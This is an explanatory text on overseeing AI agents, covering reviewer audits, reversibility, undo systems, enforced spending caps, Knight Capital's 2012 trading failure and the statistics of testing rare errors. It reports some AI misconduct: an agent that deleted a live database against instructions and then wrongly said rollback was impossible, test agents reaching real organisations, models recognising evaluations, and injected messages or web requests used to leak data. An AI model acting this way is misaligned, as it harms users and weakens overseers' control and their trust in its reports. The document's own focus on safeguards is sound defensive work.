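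The request for approval also has to show what the action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had let the agent act without asking, some because they would otherwise have faced hundreds of prompts a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effects. For instance, a command to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. The refund clerk should see "pay $60 to the card used for this order; $60 already refunded yesterday", rather than the name of a payment function.

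The shop also needs to check the clerk. IMDA recommends auditing human oversight regularly and monitoring both response time and the override rate, which is the share of the agent's proposals that the reviewer changes or rejects. If the agent is expected to make 11 errors in the 100 hard requests, a careful clerk should override about 11 proposals. If he overrides only two, either the agent has improved or he has stopped noticing errors. Response time helps show which, because a clerk who approves three-minute cases in ten seconds isn't reading them.

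Neither figure proves that the clerk is catching the right errors, since he could spend three minutes on each case and still reject the wrong ones. Airports test their security screeners more directly, using software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of bags and records whether the screener spots them. The shop could similarly add a few deliberately wrong decisions to the clerk's queue each day, and block those payments if he approves them.

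The shop could have each clerk settle some ordinary complaints every week without the agent's help, to keep their skills up. Mitchell and colleagues recommend preserving skills in this way and rotating reviewers before their attention fades. This uses some of the time the agent was meant to save, but without it the clerks would gradually lose the ability to recognise a bad decision.

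## Undoing mistakes

Some wrong decisions will get past both the check and the clerk. How much harm they do depends partly on whether the shop can undo them. Reversibility covers whether anyone can restore the earlier state, how completely, at what cost, and within what time.

| Mistake | Can the shop get back? | How completely? | At what cost? | Within what time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent orders a wrong payment, which is still on hold | Yes | Completely | A few minutes of a clerk's time | Four hours |
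| The agent pays $60 to a customer who lied | Only if she returns the money | Perhaps in part | Letters, calls and possibly a lawyer | Weeks or months |
| The agent refuses an honest customer | Partly, by paying her later | The money, but perhaps not her custom | An apology and some extra work | Until she gives up on the shop |
| The agent emails a customer's address to a stranger | No | Not at all | No price is high enough | Never |

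Labeling a mistake "reversible" hides these differences. Suppose a clerk spends $15 worth of time trying to recover a wrong $60 payment, and such attempts succeed half the time. On average, the shop recovers $30, so it is $15 better off for trying, but the mistake still costs it $45.

Whether a task can be undone also depends on the setting. Tomašev and colleagues give executing a financial trade, deleting a database and sending an email to an outsider as examples of irreversible tasks. But a company can restore a deleted database if it kept a copy, and a trader can sell what he has just bought, though perhaps at a lower price. Only the email is irreversible in almost every setting.

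### Restoring a state and compensating for an effect

Restoring means returning to the earlier state, as when the shop reloads an order record from a backup. Compensating leaves the original effect in place and makes up for it with another action, as when the shop pays a customer it wrongly refused.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for exact restoration: there must be a full record of the earlier state, whoever is acting must be able to restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. A shop's bank statement meets only the first condition, since it shows exactly what the shop paid but doesn't let the shop take the money back.

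Waghmare and Sufi, of the company Two Much Labs, sort agents' actions into five classes and suggest a policy for each. The refund examples here are not theirs.

| Class | Refund example | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Looking up an order | Act |
| Restorable | Editing a private note on the order | Act, then notify someone |
| Compensable | Booking a courier who charges $5 to cancel | Ask first, or stay within an approved budget |
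| Hard to recover | Paying a refund that only the customer can return | Ask every time |
| Irreversible | Sending a customer's details to an outsider | Never act without approval |

On its own, this policy would require a clerk to approve every refund. Waghmare and Sufi say that reversibility doesn't replace an assessment of severity. If the refund agent wrongly pays out $60, for example, the shop may never recover the money, but it can afford the loss.

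Some harms can't be reversed or compensated for. Deleting an email doesn't make its recipient forget what they read. Damages may help a customer who cut her hand on a faulty lamp, but they don't heal the hand. A correction can also come too late. If the agent tells a customer to throw away a vase that the shop wanted back, a second message won't help once she has thrown it away.

### Snapshots, delays and compensating transactions

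A snapshot is a copy of the state taken before an action. Software makes the copy, confirms that it is complete, and only then lets the agent act. To undo the action, someone restores the copy. If the copying fails, Waghmare and Sufi's scheme treats the action as though no snapshot were possible, which usually means asking for approval.

Restoring an earlier copy of the data can also erase work that other people have done since the mistake. Suppose the agent corrupts some order records at 10:00, and at noon a clerk restores the copy from 9:59. This removes the damage, but it also removes every order that customers placed in those two hours.

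Waghmare and Sufi tested three ways of undoing an agent's mistake in small text files that someone else had since edited. Restoring the whole file erased the later work in all eight cases. Restoring it only if nothing had changed since the agent's edit preserved the later work but left the mistake in place. The best method was a three-way merge, which compares the original, the agent's version and the current version. It removed the agent's edit and kept the later work when the two were in different paragraphs. When both had changed the same line, it left the decision to a person. None of the tests involved people editing a file at the same moment, which is harder to handle.

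Delayed commitment avoids the problem by holding an action before it takes effect. The agent prepares a payment, and software holds it and sends the money only if nobody cancels before the hold ends. Email programs that offer to "unsend" a message often work this way, waiting a few seconds before sending it. Databases have long had a version of this, the transaction, which groups several changes and then either commits them all or discards them all. The drawback is that a four-hour hold delays every honest customer's refund by four hours.

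Holding everything is impractical when a job takes hours or involves several companies. For such cases, the computer scientists Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed "sagas" in 1987. A saga breaks a long transaction into small ones that take effect immediately, and pairs each with a compensating transaction that reverses its effects. Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, use the example of an agent booking a trip:

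1. The agent books a flight. Software records the booking and the action that would reverse it, which is cancelling the flight.
2. The agent books a hotel, and the software records that too.
3. The agent tries to hire a car and fails.
4. The software cancels the hotel, then the flight.

The system undoes steps in reverse order because later steps may depend on earlier ones. If it cancels a traveller's bookings this way, she ends up with none, but she may owe a cancellation fee, and the hotel may have turned away another guest in the meantime.

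Cancellations can fail too. If each one succeeds 95% of the time, independently of the others, the software can undo all ten steps of a job only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). It therefore makes sense to leave any step that can't be reversed until last. The refund agent should write to the customer only after the payment has gone through, because the shop can't take back a promise she has already read.

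### Undo systems for language-model agents

An agent's mistake can affect the outside world and the agent's context, which is the text the model is working from. *Revisable by Design* (2026) points out that software can always roll back the context by deleting the latest part, but can only partly undo the effects on the world.

Rolling back only the agent's context or only its environment can cause new mistakes. If a shop resets its agent's context after a refund has gone out, the agent may pay the same refund again. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) notes that correcting an agent's information doesn't repair what its earlier actions changed. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes a system that restores both together and keeps a record of earlier attempts so the agent can use what it learned.

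*GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) was an early design for undoing agents' actions. It was meant to let people judge an action by its result instead of approving it beforehand, which is acceptable only if they can reverse a bad result. When an agent used another company's service, GoEX looked up the reverse action in a table. If it found none, it had the language model write one, and then recorded whether the reversal worked. For databases, it could hold a transaction open until the user confirmed it, or have the model write a reversing command and test it on a small artificial database.

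Patil and colleagues accepted that a model might get a new reversal wrong once. That risk is reasonable for a chat message but not for a company's payroll. They described their design but did not measure how often its undo worked. For actions that can't be undone, such as sending an email, they relied on restricting what the agent could access.

Later systems applied sagas to agents. SagaLLM, from 2025, has a language model plan the whole job in advance, including a compensating action for each step. Perera and colleagues' system, RAC, lets the agent decide as it goes, while separate software logs every action and handles recovery. When an action fails, the software retries it, then looks for an alternative. If neither works, it reverses the agent's logged actions, starting with the most recent.

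In their hardest test of undoing mistakes, the researchers had an agent book flights for three people and rigged the third booking to fail, so the agent needed to cancel the other two. They ran each system three times with each of two models.

| System | Successful runs with Gemini 2.5 Flash | Successful runs with GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Agent with instructions on how to recover | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
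| SagaLLM | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| RAC | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

Three runs are too few to establish a recovery rate. A system with a 30% recovery rate has about a 19% chance of succeeding in exactly two of three runs, while one with a 90% rate has about a 24% chance. Perera and colleagues were also testing their own system, and they had to modify SagaLLM because its published code didn't run properly for them. But the complete failure with GPT-5.4, the stronger model, suggests that better reasoning alone doesn't solve the problem.

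RAC did much better on simulated customer service, succeeding in 97% of airline tasks and all retail tasks. These figures include runs in which the agent handed the case to a person without leaving unwanted effects behind. The researchers counted 81% of the airline tasks and 89% of the retail tasks as fully completed.

Compensation can itself go wrong. On a scheduling task with no spending limit, SagaLLM got stuck making new plans and carried out about 34,000 unnecessary compensations. If RAC can't find a way to reverse an action, it treats the action as having no side effects. This is the wrong default, because the actions with no reversal include the most dangerous ones. Waghmare and Sufi's classifier instead treats any action it doesn't recognise as irreversible.

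Another approach is to stop an agent from doing anything it can't undo. In *POLAR* (Kang, Cho et al., 2026), a person writes down in advance how to undo what each of the agent's tools does. Before each change, software looks for a way to reverse it and scores that way from 0 to 1, with deductions for losses such as cancellation fees. The worst step determines the score, and the software blocks the change if the score is below 0.8.

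They tested this on simulated customer service with six models. In the airline tasks, average scores rose by 0.11 to 0.18 for the four weaker models and fell for the two stronger ones. In the retail tasks, five of the six models did worse, and one fell from 0.46 to 0.21. These scores measure completed tasks, not harm prevented, so we can't tell from them whether the blocking was worthwhile. The lower scores do show that blocking can keep an agent from completing legitimate requests, since some of these, such as refunds, are hard to undo.

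Most agents have nothing like these systems. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, calls rollback the rarest capability it examined, and says that undoing outside effects such as payments is rarer still.

### Why irreversibility raises the bar

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied how to decide whether to develop a natural area. A developer can build next year on land he leaves wild today, but he can't turn a building site back into wilderness. If he may learn something useful in the meantime, leaving the land alone has extra value, called option value, because it keeps both choices open. This is true even if he doesn't mind taking risks.

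Suppose an action gains 100 with probability 0.9 and otherwise loses 600. Acting at once is worth

0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 600 = 30.

Waiting for the facts costs 10, but then nobody acts in the bad case, so waiting is worth

0.9 × 100 − 10 = 80.

If an undo costs 20 and averts the loss, acting at once with the undo available is worth

0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 20 = 88.

The undo is better than waiting, even though it costs twice as much, because it is needed only one time in ten.

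With the same figures but no undo, acting at once is better than waiting only if the action succeeds more than 98.3% of the time. With the undo, a success rate above 50% is enough.

This assumes that the undo always works and that someone notices the mistake in time to use it. If both happen with probability *q*, and the full loss of 600 otherwise remains, acting with the undo is worth

88 − 60 × (1 − *q*).

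At a recovery rate of two in three, that comes to 68, which is worse than waiting. The undo has to succeed about 87% of the time to match waiting. An organisation that relies on an undo to justify autonomy needs to measure how often the undo works.

Waiting can be irreversible too. If a bank investigates for an hour before freezing a stolen card, it may lose the money for good, whereas it can undo a freeze in seconds. In that case, Arrow and Fisher's argument is a reason to freeze the card at once.

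### How common irreversible actions are

In Anthropic's 2026 study, 0.8% of a random sample of 998,481 actions appeared irreversible, or about 8,000 actions. Anthropic gives sending an email to a customer as an example. Claude classified each action based on the action and its context, and for privacy reasons Anthropic's staff couldn't inspect the underlying data. Claude also couldn't reliably distinguish real actions from tests.

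The 0.8% figure is a poor guide to any particular job because software engineering made up nearly half the sample, and coding agents make long series of file edits, most of which are easy to reverse. Even at that rate, irreversible actions add up over a long job. If each action independently had a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, a job of 100 actions would have a 55% chance of including at least one.

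Waghmare and Sufi counted tools instead of actions, and classed 115 of 536 (21%) as irreversible. The two figures are compatible, because agents may rarely use the irreversible tools. But the labels are uncertain. When Sufi reviewed 148 of them, mostly by approving an AI system's suggestions, his rating matched the original label for only 75. He rated 67 of the other 73 tools as harder to undo than the original label did.

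Toolmakers' marks don't settle the matter either. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, lets toolmakers mark a tool as read-only or destructive. Waghmare and Sufi converted these marks into their own classes and found that the results differed from the existing labels for 118 of 481 tools. For 20 tools, an agent following the marks would have acted without the approval that the existing labels required.

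Some actions can't be labelled simply as harmless or destructive. Closing a browser tab can be either, depending on the browser and the page. Waghmare and Sufi typed text into web pages, closed the tab and reopened it. Chromium and Firefox restored unsaved text in a plain box but Safari did not, and all three lost text in a more elaborate editor.

### When reversible actions do lasting damage

Many reversible actions can add up to an irreversible change. Suppose the payment provider lets the shop recall a refund until the end of the next working day, and each recall takes a clerk 15 minutes. One clerk can recall 32 refunds in eight hours. If the agent misreads the policy and pays 400 wrong refunds in a day, the clerk won't have time to recall 368 of them, worth about $22,000, although any one of them could have been reversed.

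The same applies to the decision to use the agent at all. The shop can switch the agent off at any time, but if it has already let its clerks go, it may have nobody left who can do the work.

Actions that are harmless separately can also do harm together. An agent that reads a customer's record and then opens a web page appears only to have read things, but the web address it requests can carry the record to an outsider. Waghmare and Sufi replayed recorded runs to see which actions different approval rules would have paused. A rule requiring approval only for actions that change something would have paused 18 of 29 attacks. A rule that also treated web requests as possible leaks once the agent had read any data would have paused all 29. Across 1,209 harmless runs, the simpler rule would have led to 1,895 approval requests, and the broader rule to only nine more. The recordings all came from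 one older model, so the broader rule may perform differently with newer agents.

An undo can also fail along with the system it is meant to restore. If the agent's login can delete both the order database and its backups, a single mistake can destroy both. If a saga's log is on the server that crashed, the software has no list of what to cancel.

A case from July 2025 shows the danger of relying on an agent's account of what can be recovered. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an application with an AI agent from the software company Replit. He had told the agent to make no further changes without permission, but it deleted his live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. The agent then told him that a rollback was impossible, but Lemkin tried one and it worked.

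The rollback recovered the records but not the time he had lost or his trust in the product. Replit could only try to compensate him for those losses, and its chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and offered a refund. Masad also announced that Replit would separate development databases from live ones, so that an agent working on an application couldn't reach its real data.

Lemkin was lucky that the agent underestimated what could be restored. If it had told him that a backup existed when there was none, he might have found out only after the deletion. The refund shop should therefore find out what it can restore before it gives the agent any autonomy. With the agent switched off, a clerk could practise restoring a copy of the order database from backups that the agent's login can't reach, and time how long it takes.

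## Limiting the harm a failure can cause

Restoring the order database doesn't bring back money that has already left the shop's account. For mistakes that nobody can undo, or that nobody notices in time, the shop needs bounded consequences, meaning a limit on losses that holds even if the agent behaves wrongly.

If a shop lets an agent issue refunds, its payment system can reject any refund that would take the day's total above $80,000. The shop then can't refund more than that in a day, even if the agent misreads the policy, believes a false claim or keeps repeating the same refund. Telling the agent to refund no more than $80,000 a day doesn't give the same protection, because it works only if the agent obeys.

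### How much a fault can cost before someone stops it

Without a cap, the shop can estimate the damage from a fault as

loss before a stop = actions per unit of time × loss per action × intervention time.

Suppose a software fault makes the agent issue ten wrong $200 refunds a second, and payments are instant. If the shop still compares payments with orders every hour, the intervention time is up to 90 minutes, or 5,400 seconds. The fault could therefore cost

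10 × $200 × 5,400 = $10.8 million.

The cap stops the payments after 40 seconds and limits the loss to $80,000. A clerk who made the same mistake while handling one request every three minutes would lose only $6,000 in 90 minutes, so a cap may be essential for an agent even though clerks never needed one.

The shop's refund requests total about $60,000 on an ordinary day, so the cap leaves some room for busier days. A lower cap would reduce the worst possible loss but delay honest customers' refunds more often.

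The cap does not stop smaller losses, such as the $1,200 a day that the agent's usual errors cost. Even an agent that approved every request would pay out only about $60,000 a day, which is below the cap, so the shop needs other checks to catch it. The cap resets at midnight, so a fault that starts just before then could use up two days' allowance within minutes. The shop can prevent this by keeping payments frozen after they reach the cap until a manager has found the cause.

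### Kinds of limit and who enforces them

IMDA recommends limiting an agent's access to tools and data, its autonomy, and what it can affect if it malfunctions. Organisations can use several kinds of limit, each enforced by a different person or system.

| Kind of limit | Example | Who or what enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The refund agent can read orders but not staff records | The database's access controls, which an administrator sets |
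| Permitted actions | It can refund only the card that paid for the order | Code in the payment tool |
| Amount | $200 per refund and $80,000 a day | The payment system |
| Rate | Five refunds a minute | Software between the agent and the payment system |
| Physical force | A robot arm can push only so hard | A separate safety controller, or motors too weak to push harder |
| Separation | The agent's computer has no connection to the warehouse machinery | Network equipment, or the absence of a cable |

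These limits work best together. A $200 limit on each refund would not have prevented the $10.8 million loss, because the fault issued 54,000 refunds of $200 each. A limit of five refunds a minute would have cut the loss over 90 minutes to $90,000, but without the daily cap, the loss would have kept growing until someone intervened.

*Toward a Science of Intent* (Armesto and Kolb, 2026) gives an example of the same problem. A company lets an agent rebook employees' flights without approval if the trip is domestic, the cabin class stays the same, and the new fare is at most $200 higher. Each rebooking may be acceptable, but 500 of them could add $100,000 to travel spending. Armesto and Kolb argue that permission for each step isn't enough and that the sequence needs its own constraints, including one on cumulative risk. Their paper is conceptual and doesn't test a system with such constraints.

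IMDA describes a payroll agent at Terminal 3, a data privacy company. Before each monthly run, the human resources director limits the agent's total payments to the sum of base salaries plus a margin. Secure hardware checks every action against this authorisation and blocks anything outside it. A limit alone wouldn't stop the agent from sending everyone's salary to the wrong accounts, so the hardware also keeps the bank details, and the agent sees only reference codes for employees. This account comes from the company itself and doesn't include test results.

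Many of the business programs that the drug company MSD buys now come with agents. By default, MSD confines each agent to the program it came with, so an agent that malfunctions can damage the data in that program but can't access the others.

The agent must not be able to change its own limits. If its login can edit the file that stores the $80,000 cap, the cap again depends on the agent behaving well. IMDA adds that employees shouldn't be able to give an agent permissions they don't have themselves. Otherwise a clerk who can approve refunds of up to $200 could get around that limit by asking the agent to pay $2,000.

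### Why enforced limits are stronger than instructions

The refund agent has access to only one conversation at a time, so it may lack the total the shop has already paid out that day. Even when an agent has the information it needs, it may not follow an instruction every time. If it follows the instruction in 99.9% of cases, it has about a 63% chance of failing to do so at least once in 1,000 requests. A customer's message may also contain text that causes the agent to ignore the instruction.

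More importantly, an instruction tends to fail when the agent does. If the agent has misunderstood its task badly enough to pay thousands of wrong refunds, the shop can't count on it to have understood the rule against it. The payment system adds up the refunds correctly no matter how confused the agent is.

Hong and colleagues put the full rules in agents' instructions, then ran the same tasks with and without checks that enforced rules in code. They found that these checks, which they call "symbolic guardrails", prevented violations without reducing the number of completed tasks.

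| Tasks and model | Runs that broke an enforceable rule, without checks | Tasks completed, without checks | Tasks completed, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline service, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline service, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| In-car assistant, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |
| Medical records with manipulative users, GPT-5 | 62% | Not measured | Not measured |

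With the checks on, the software rejected every action that would have broken these rules. The increases in completed tasks were statistically significant for the in-car and medical tasks, but the increases for the 50 airline tasks could be due to chance.

Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 also reduced violations on the airline tasks from 52% to 20%, and newer models would probably do better. But a lower violation rate doesn't limit the harm each remaining violation can cause. If one bad action can cost $10 million, a shop whose agent commits only one violation a year still needs a cap on the loss from any single action.

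The checks cover only rules that someone has thought of and can express in code, so they leave out rules about tone or invented information. Even a correct check on each action doesn't limit the total across all actions unless someone writes a rule for that too.

### Knight Capital and the limits on automated trading

Stock markets had to deal with fast automated mistakes long before AI agents existed. In 2010 some American brokers let customers' computers send orders directly to an exchange without any checks. *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), from the US market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), estimates the damage that could result from a faulty program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody notices for two minutes, the program sends 120,000 orders worth $720 million. The broker could sell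 the shares again, so it wouldn't lose that whole amount, but a 5% fall in their price would cost it $36 million.

The SEC therefore adopted Rule 15c3-5, whose text appears in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011). Brokers must have controls designed to reject:

- orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a preset total
- orders with an unreasonable price or size
- orders that look like duplicates

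These checks must happen before an order reaches the market. With narrow exceptions, they must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", so a customer can't loosen the limits on its own trading. The broker must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

Knight Capital, which accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, was already subject to this rule when its software failed on 1 August 2012. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the failure. Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to trading venues. It still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight moved the counter that signalled to Power Peg when an order was complete, without retesting the function.

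In July 2012 Knight began installing new code on the router's eight servers. The code reused the setting that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked the work. When the market opened on 1 August, the setting switched on Power Peg on that server, and Power Peg no longer stopped when it should.

While handling 212 customer orders, the router made 4 million trades in 45 minutes. Knight ended up with unwanted holdings of about $3.5 billion in some shares, and had sold about $3.15 billion of others that it didn't own. It lost over $460 million, which works out as

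1,480 trades a second × $115 per trade × 2,700 seconds ≈ $460 million.

No single trade was dangerous. The loss was so large because the router traded quickly and Knight took 45 minutes to stop it.

Knight had a $2 million position limit on the account that collected the unexplained trades, but no software enforced it. The unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so an automatic stop at $2 million would have halted the router after about a second.

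Instead, Knight relied on people watching a screen. The monitoring program showed positions only after the trades had happened, raised no alarm, and didn't display the limits. Senior staff saw a huge position building up but couldn't quickly tell where it came from. Before the market opened, the system had also sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, and Power Peg started running on those too.

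Knight paid a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings. The case was the first enforcement action under the rule, according to the SEC (2013). Daniel Hawke, who led the SEC's market abuse unit, said firms should consider how each component might malfunction and "what safety nets are in place to limit the harm it could cause."

### Robots that work beside people

Traditional industrial robots work behind fences because they are strong enough to kill someone. Robots that share a workspace with people need other limits. ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 international specification since incorporated into the main safety standard for industrial robots, describes two that are relevant here.

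One way to limit harm is to slow or stop the robot as a person approaches. The distance at which it must react depends on its intervention time. Suppose someone walks towards a robot arm at 1.6 m/s while the arm moves towards them at 1 m/s, and the arm takes 0.1 seconds to react and another 0.4 seconds to brake. The person covers 0.8 m in that half-second, and the arm covers about 0.3 m. The robot must therefore start responding when they are at least 1.1 m apart, plus a margin for sensor errors.

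The other approach is to allow contact but limit its force. If all the energy of a collision goes into compressing the part of the body that the robot hits, the highest safe speed is

*v* = *F* / √(*μk*),

where *F* is the permitted force, *k* is the stiffness of that part of the body, and *μ* combines the masses of the person and the robot:

*μ* = 1 / (1/*m*ₚ + 1/*m*ᵣ).

For a brief knock to the chest, the specification allows 280 newtons, twice the limit for steady pressure. It treats the chest as a 40 kg mass with a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre. If the moving part of the robot has an effective mass of 10 kg, *μ* is 8 kg and the highest safe speed is about 0.63 m/s. A robot carrying a heavier load would have to move more slowly.

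A safety controller separate from the program that plans the robot's movements can keep the arm below 0.63 m/s. It would still do so if engineers replaced that program with a trained model whose choices nobody can fully predict. A force limit also applies when the sensors fail to detect a person, whereas keeping the robot at a distance depends on detecting them.

The harm also depends on what the robot is holding. A force of 140 newtons through a padded gripper is a firm push, but through a knife blade it could cause a deep wound. Engineers therefore have to assess the tool and the workpiece along with the arm.

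### Losses that a limit doesn't cover

A limit on one system may not limit the loss from many copies of it. If the shop runs 20 copies of its agent, each with its own $80,000 daily cap, a fault that affects all of them could cost $1.6 million a day. The cap should apply to the shop's whole account, just as Rule 15c3-5 requires a total for the whole broker. Copies can easily share a fault. At Knight, a repair spread the problem from one server to the other seven.

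A company that sells the same agent to many shops creates a similar risk on a larger scale. Suppose 500 shops use it, each with an $80,000 cap and a 1% chance of a runaway fault on any given day. If the faults are independent, about five shops reach their caps each day and lose $400,000 in total. If every fault comes from the shared model, nothing happens on most days, but about once every 100 days all 500 shops reach their caps and lose $40 million. The average loss is the same in both cases. The caps limit each shop's loss, but so many losses at once could ruin a payment provider or insurer that serves all the shops.

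A limit on the operator's own losses can also fail to protect other people. Knight's trades made up more than half of all trading in 37 stocks, whose prices moved by more than 10%. As a result, some other traders got worse prices and some got better ones. A cap on Knight's losses would have protected other traders only by stopping its trading.

The refund cap doesn't limit customers' losses. If the agent wrongly refuses every honest request, customers lose up to $60,000 a day, but the cap never takes effect because no money leaves the shop. The cap can even harm customers, because once a fault has used it up, everyone else has to wait for their refund. To protect them, the shop would need a different limit, such as sending all refusals to a clerk once the agent has refused more than 100 requests in a day.

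Errors can also pass between systems. In IMDA's example, an agent invents an inventory figure, which leads to orders for far too much or too little stock later in the supply chain. A spending limit on the first agent wouldn't help, because that agent doesn't spend any money.

### Limits that nobody has tested

When Knight reviewed its controls before the accident, its staff mostly listed the existing ones and confirmed that they worked as intended, without asking what would happen if the router malfunctioned. For example, one control limited how far an order's price could be from the market price, but it didn't apply to orders that arrived before the market opened, and all 212 orders involved in the accident arrived before then.

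Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally kept using data from a weekend test after real trading began on Monday and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that system and added an item to a checklist, but it didn't examine whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders.

AI developers have made similar assumptions about separation, and some were wrong. In 2026, several laboratories disclosed that agents being tested had reached real organisations through misconfigured test environments. An organisation should treat a test as though the agent were already in use until someone has confirmed that the test environment is closed.

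IMDA recommends attempting forbidden actions before deployment to confirm that the restrictions work. The refund shop could do this cheaply by lowering the daily cap to $100 and using its own bank cards. A tester would first try to refund $101, then send two $60 refunds at the same moment. If the payment system checks both against the total before recording either, it will pay $120 despite the cap. The tester should also disconnect the record of the day's total and confirm that the system then refuses all refunds instead of treating the total as zero. Finally, the tester should log in as the agent and try to raise the cap.

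## Test evidence and release in stages

A tester can check in an afternoon whether the daily cap works, but estimating how often the agent makes a serious mistake takes much longer because serious mistakes are rare.

In the shop's trial, the agent decided 2% of requests wrongly, but most of those errors cost about $60 each. The shop is more worried about errors such as sending one customer's address to another customer. Before it stops checking the agent's work, it wants evidence that such errors occur in fewer than 1 in 10,000 cases.

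### How many clean cases a claim needs

If each case has a probability *p* of a serious error, the chance of getting through *n* cases without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The shop needs *n* to be large enough that an agent exactly at the limit would have only a 5% chance of a clean run:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3 / *p*.

This approximation, which statisticians call the rule of three, works because ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small.

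| Claim about serious errors | Clean cases needed | Time at 1,000 cases a day |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 in 100 | 300 | Under a day |
| Fewer than 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 3 days |
| Fewer than 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 30 days |
| Fewer than 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | About 8 years |

The shop therefore needs 30 days without a serious error to claim its rate "at 95% confidence", which means that an agent with a rate of 1 in 10,000 or worse would pass the test at most 5% of the time. The probability that an agent that has passed is good enough may not be 95%, because it also depends on how likely that was before the test.

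Good agents often fail this test. An agent that makes one serious error per 30,000 cases on average, a third of the rate the shop allows, has only a 37% chance of handling 30,000 cases without one. If one error occurs, the shop needs about 47,400 cases in total to support the same claim. If two occur, it needs about 63,000.

The shop has to choose the length of the test in advance. If it plans for 30,000 cases and extends the test to 47,400 only because it has seen an error, the chance of accepting an agent exactly at the limit rises from 5% to nearly 8%, and each further extension raises it again.

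Somebody also has to recognise the serious errors. A clerk who spends three minutes on each of 30,000 cases needs 1,500 hours to check them all. If clerks notice only half of the serious errors, the shop needs twice as many apparently clean cases for the same strength of evidence.

### What breaks the calculation

The rule of three assumes that cases are independent, the system stays the same, and test conditions match real use.

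Errors often come in clusters. If the agent misreads a new clause in the returns policy, it may make the same mistake on every request the clause affects. Suppose requests come in batches of ten so similar that the agent gets either all of them right or all of them wrong. Then 30,000 clean cases count as only 3,000 independent ones, which supports a claimed error rate of at most 1 in 1,000.

If the supplier replaces the model on day 20, the first 20,000 cases are evidence about a system the shop no longer uses. A shop whose supplier updates the model every three weeks could never finish a 30-day test of one version. It can ask the supplier for a fixed version, but suppliers eventually retire old ones. The same problem arises when the shop changes the agent's instructions or tools. Some of the earlier evidence probably still applies after a small change, but the formula can't be used to calculate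 how much.

Conditions can also change after a test. A test in June won't include returns of unwanted Christmas presents, and dishonest customers may need several months to discover which false claims the agent accepts. Keeping requests within the operational design domain (the conditions the system was built for) helps more with seasonal changes than with dishonesty, because a dishonest message can meet every condition software can check.

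A system can also behave differently because it is being tested. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during those tests. The US Environmental Protection Agency announced in 2015 that the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on the road.

Nobody has to deliberately program this into a language model. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models a mixture of transcripts from tests and from real use. Shown one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. A model that recognises a test could act differently in it, though this doesn't prove that it will. The shop should therefore test the agent on real requests, through tools that look exactly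 like the real ones, and avoid giveaways such as a customer called "Test User".

### Why testing can't establish very low rates

For a refund agent, 30,000 cases is a manageable number. For systems that can kill people, the numbers quickly become impossible.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered flight software that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, which is a rate of one failure in ten billion hours. Testing a single copy long enough to expect one failure would take over a million years, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

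According to Butler and Finelli, engineers can't avoid this by combining several programs, each with a failure rate high enough to measure. If three programs each fail once in 1,000 hours and the failures are independent, all three would fail in the same hour only once in a billion hours. But Butler and Finelli argued that engineers would have to demonstrate the independence, and that measuring such rare joint failures takes as long as testing one extremely reliable program.

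In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion by another route. They asked what someone with almost no prior opinion about a system should expect after it has run for a time *t*₀ without failing. The chance that it will run for a further time *t* without failing is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

After 30 clean days, the shop could therefore expect only a 50% chance of another 30 clean days. By the same reasoning, a system that has run perfectly for a year has a 1% chance of running perfectly for another 99 years. Any greater confidence must come from something other than the test.

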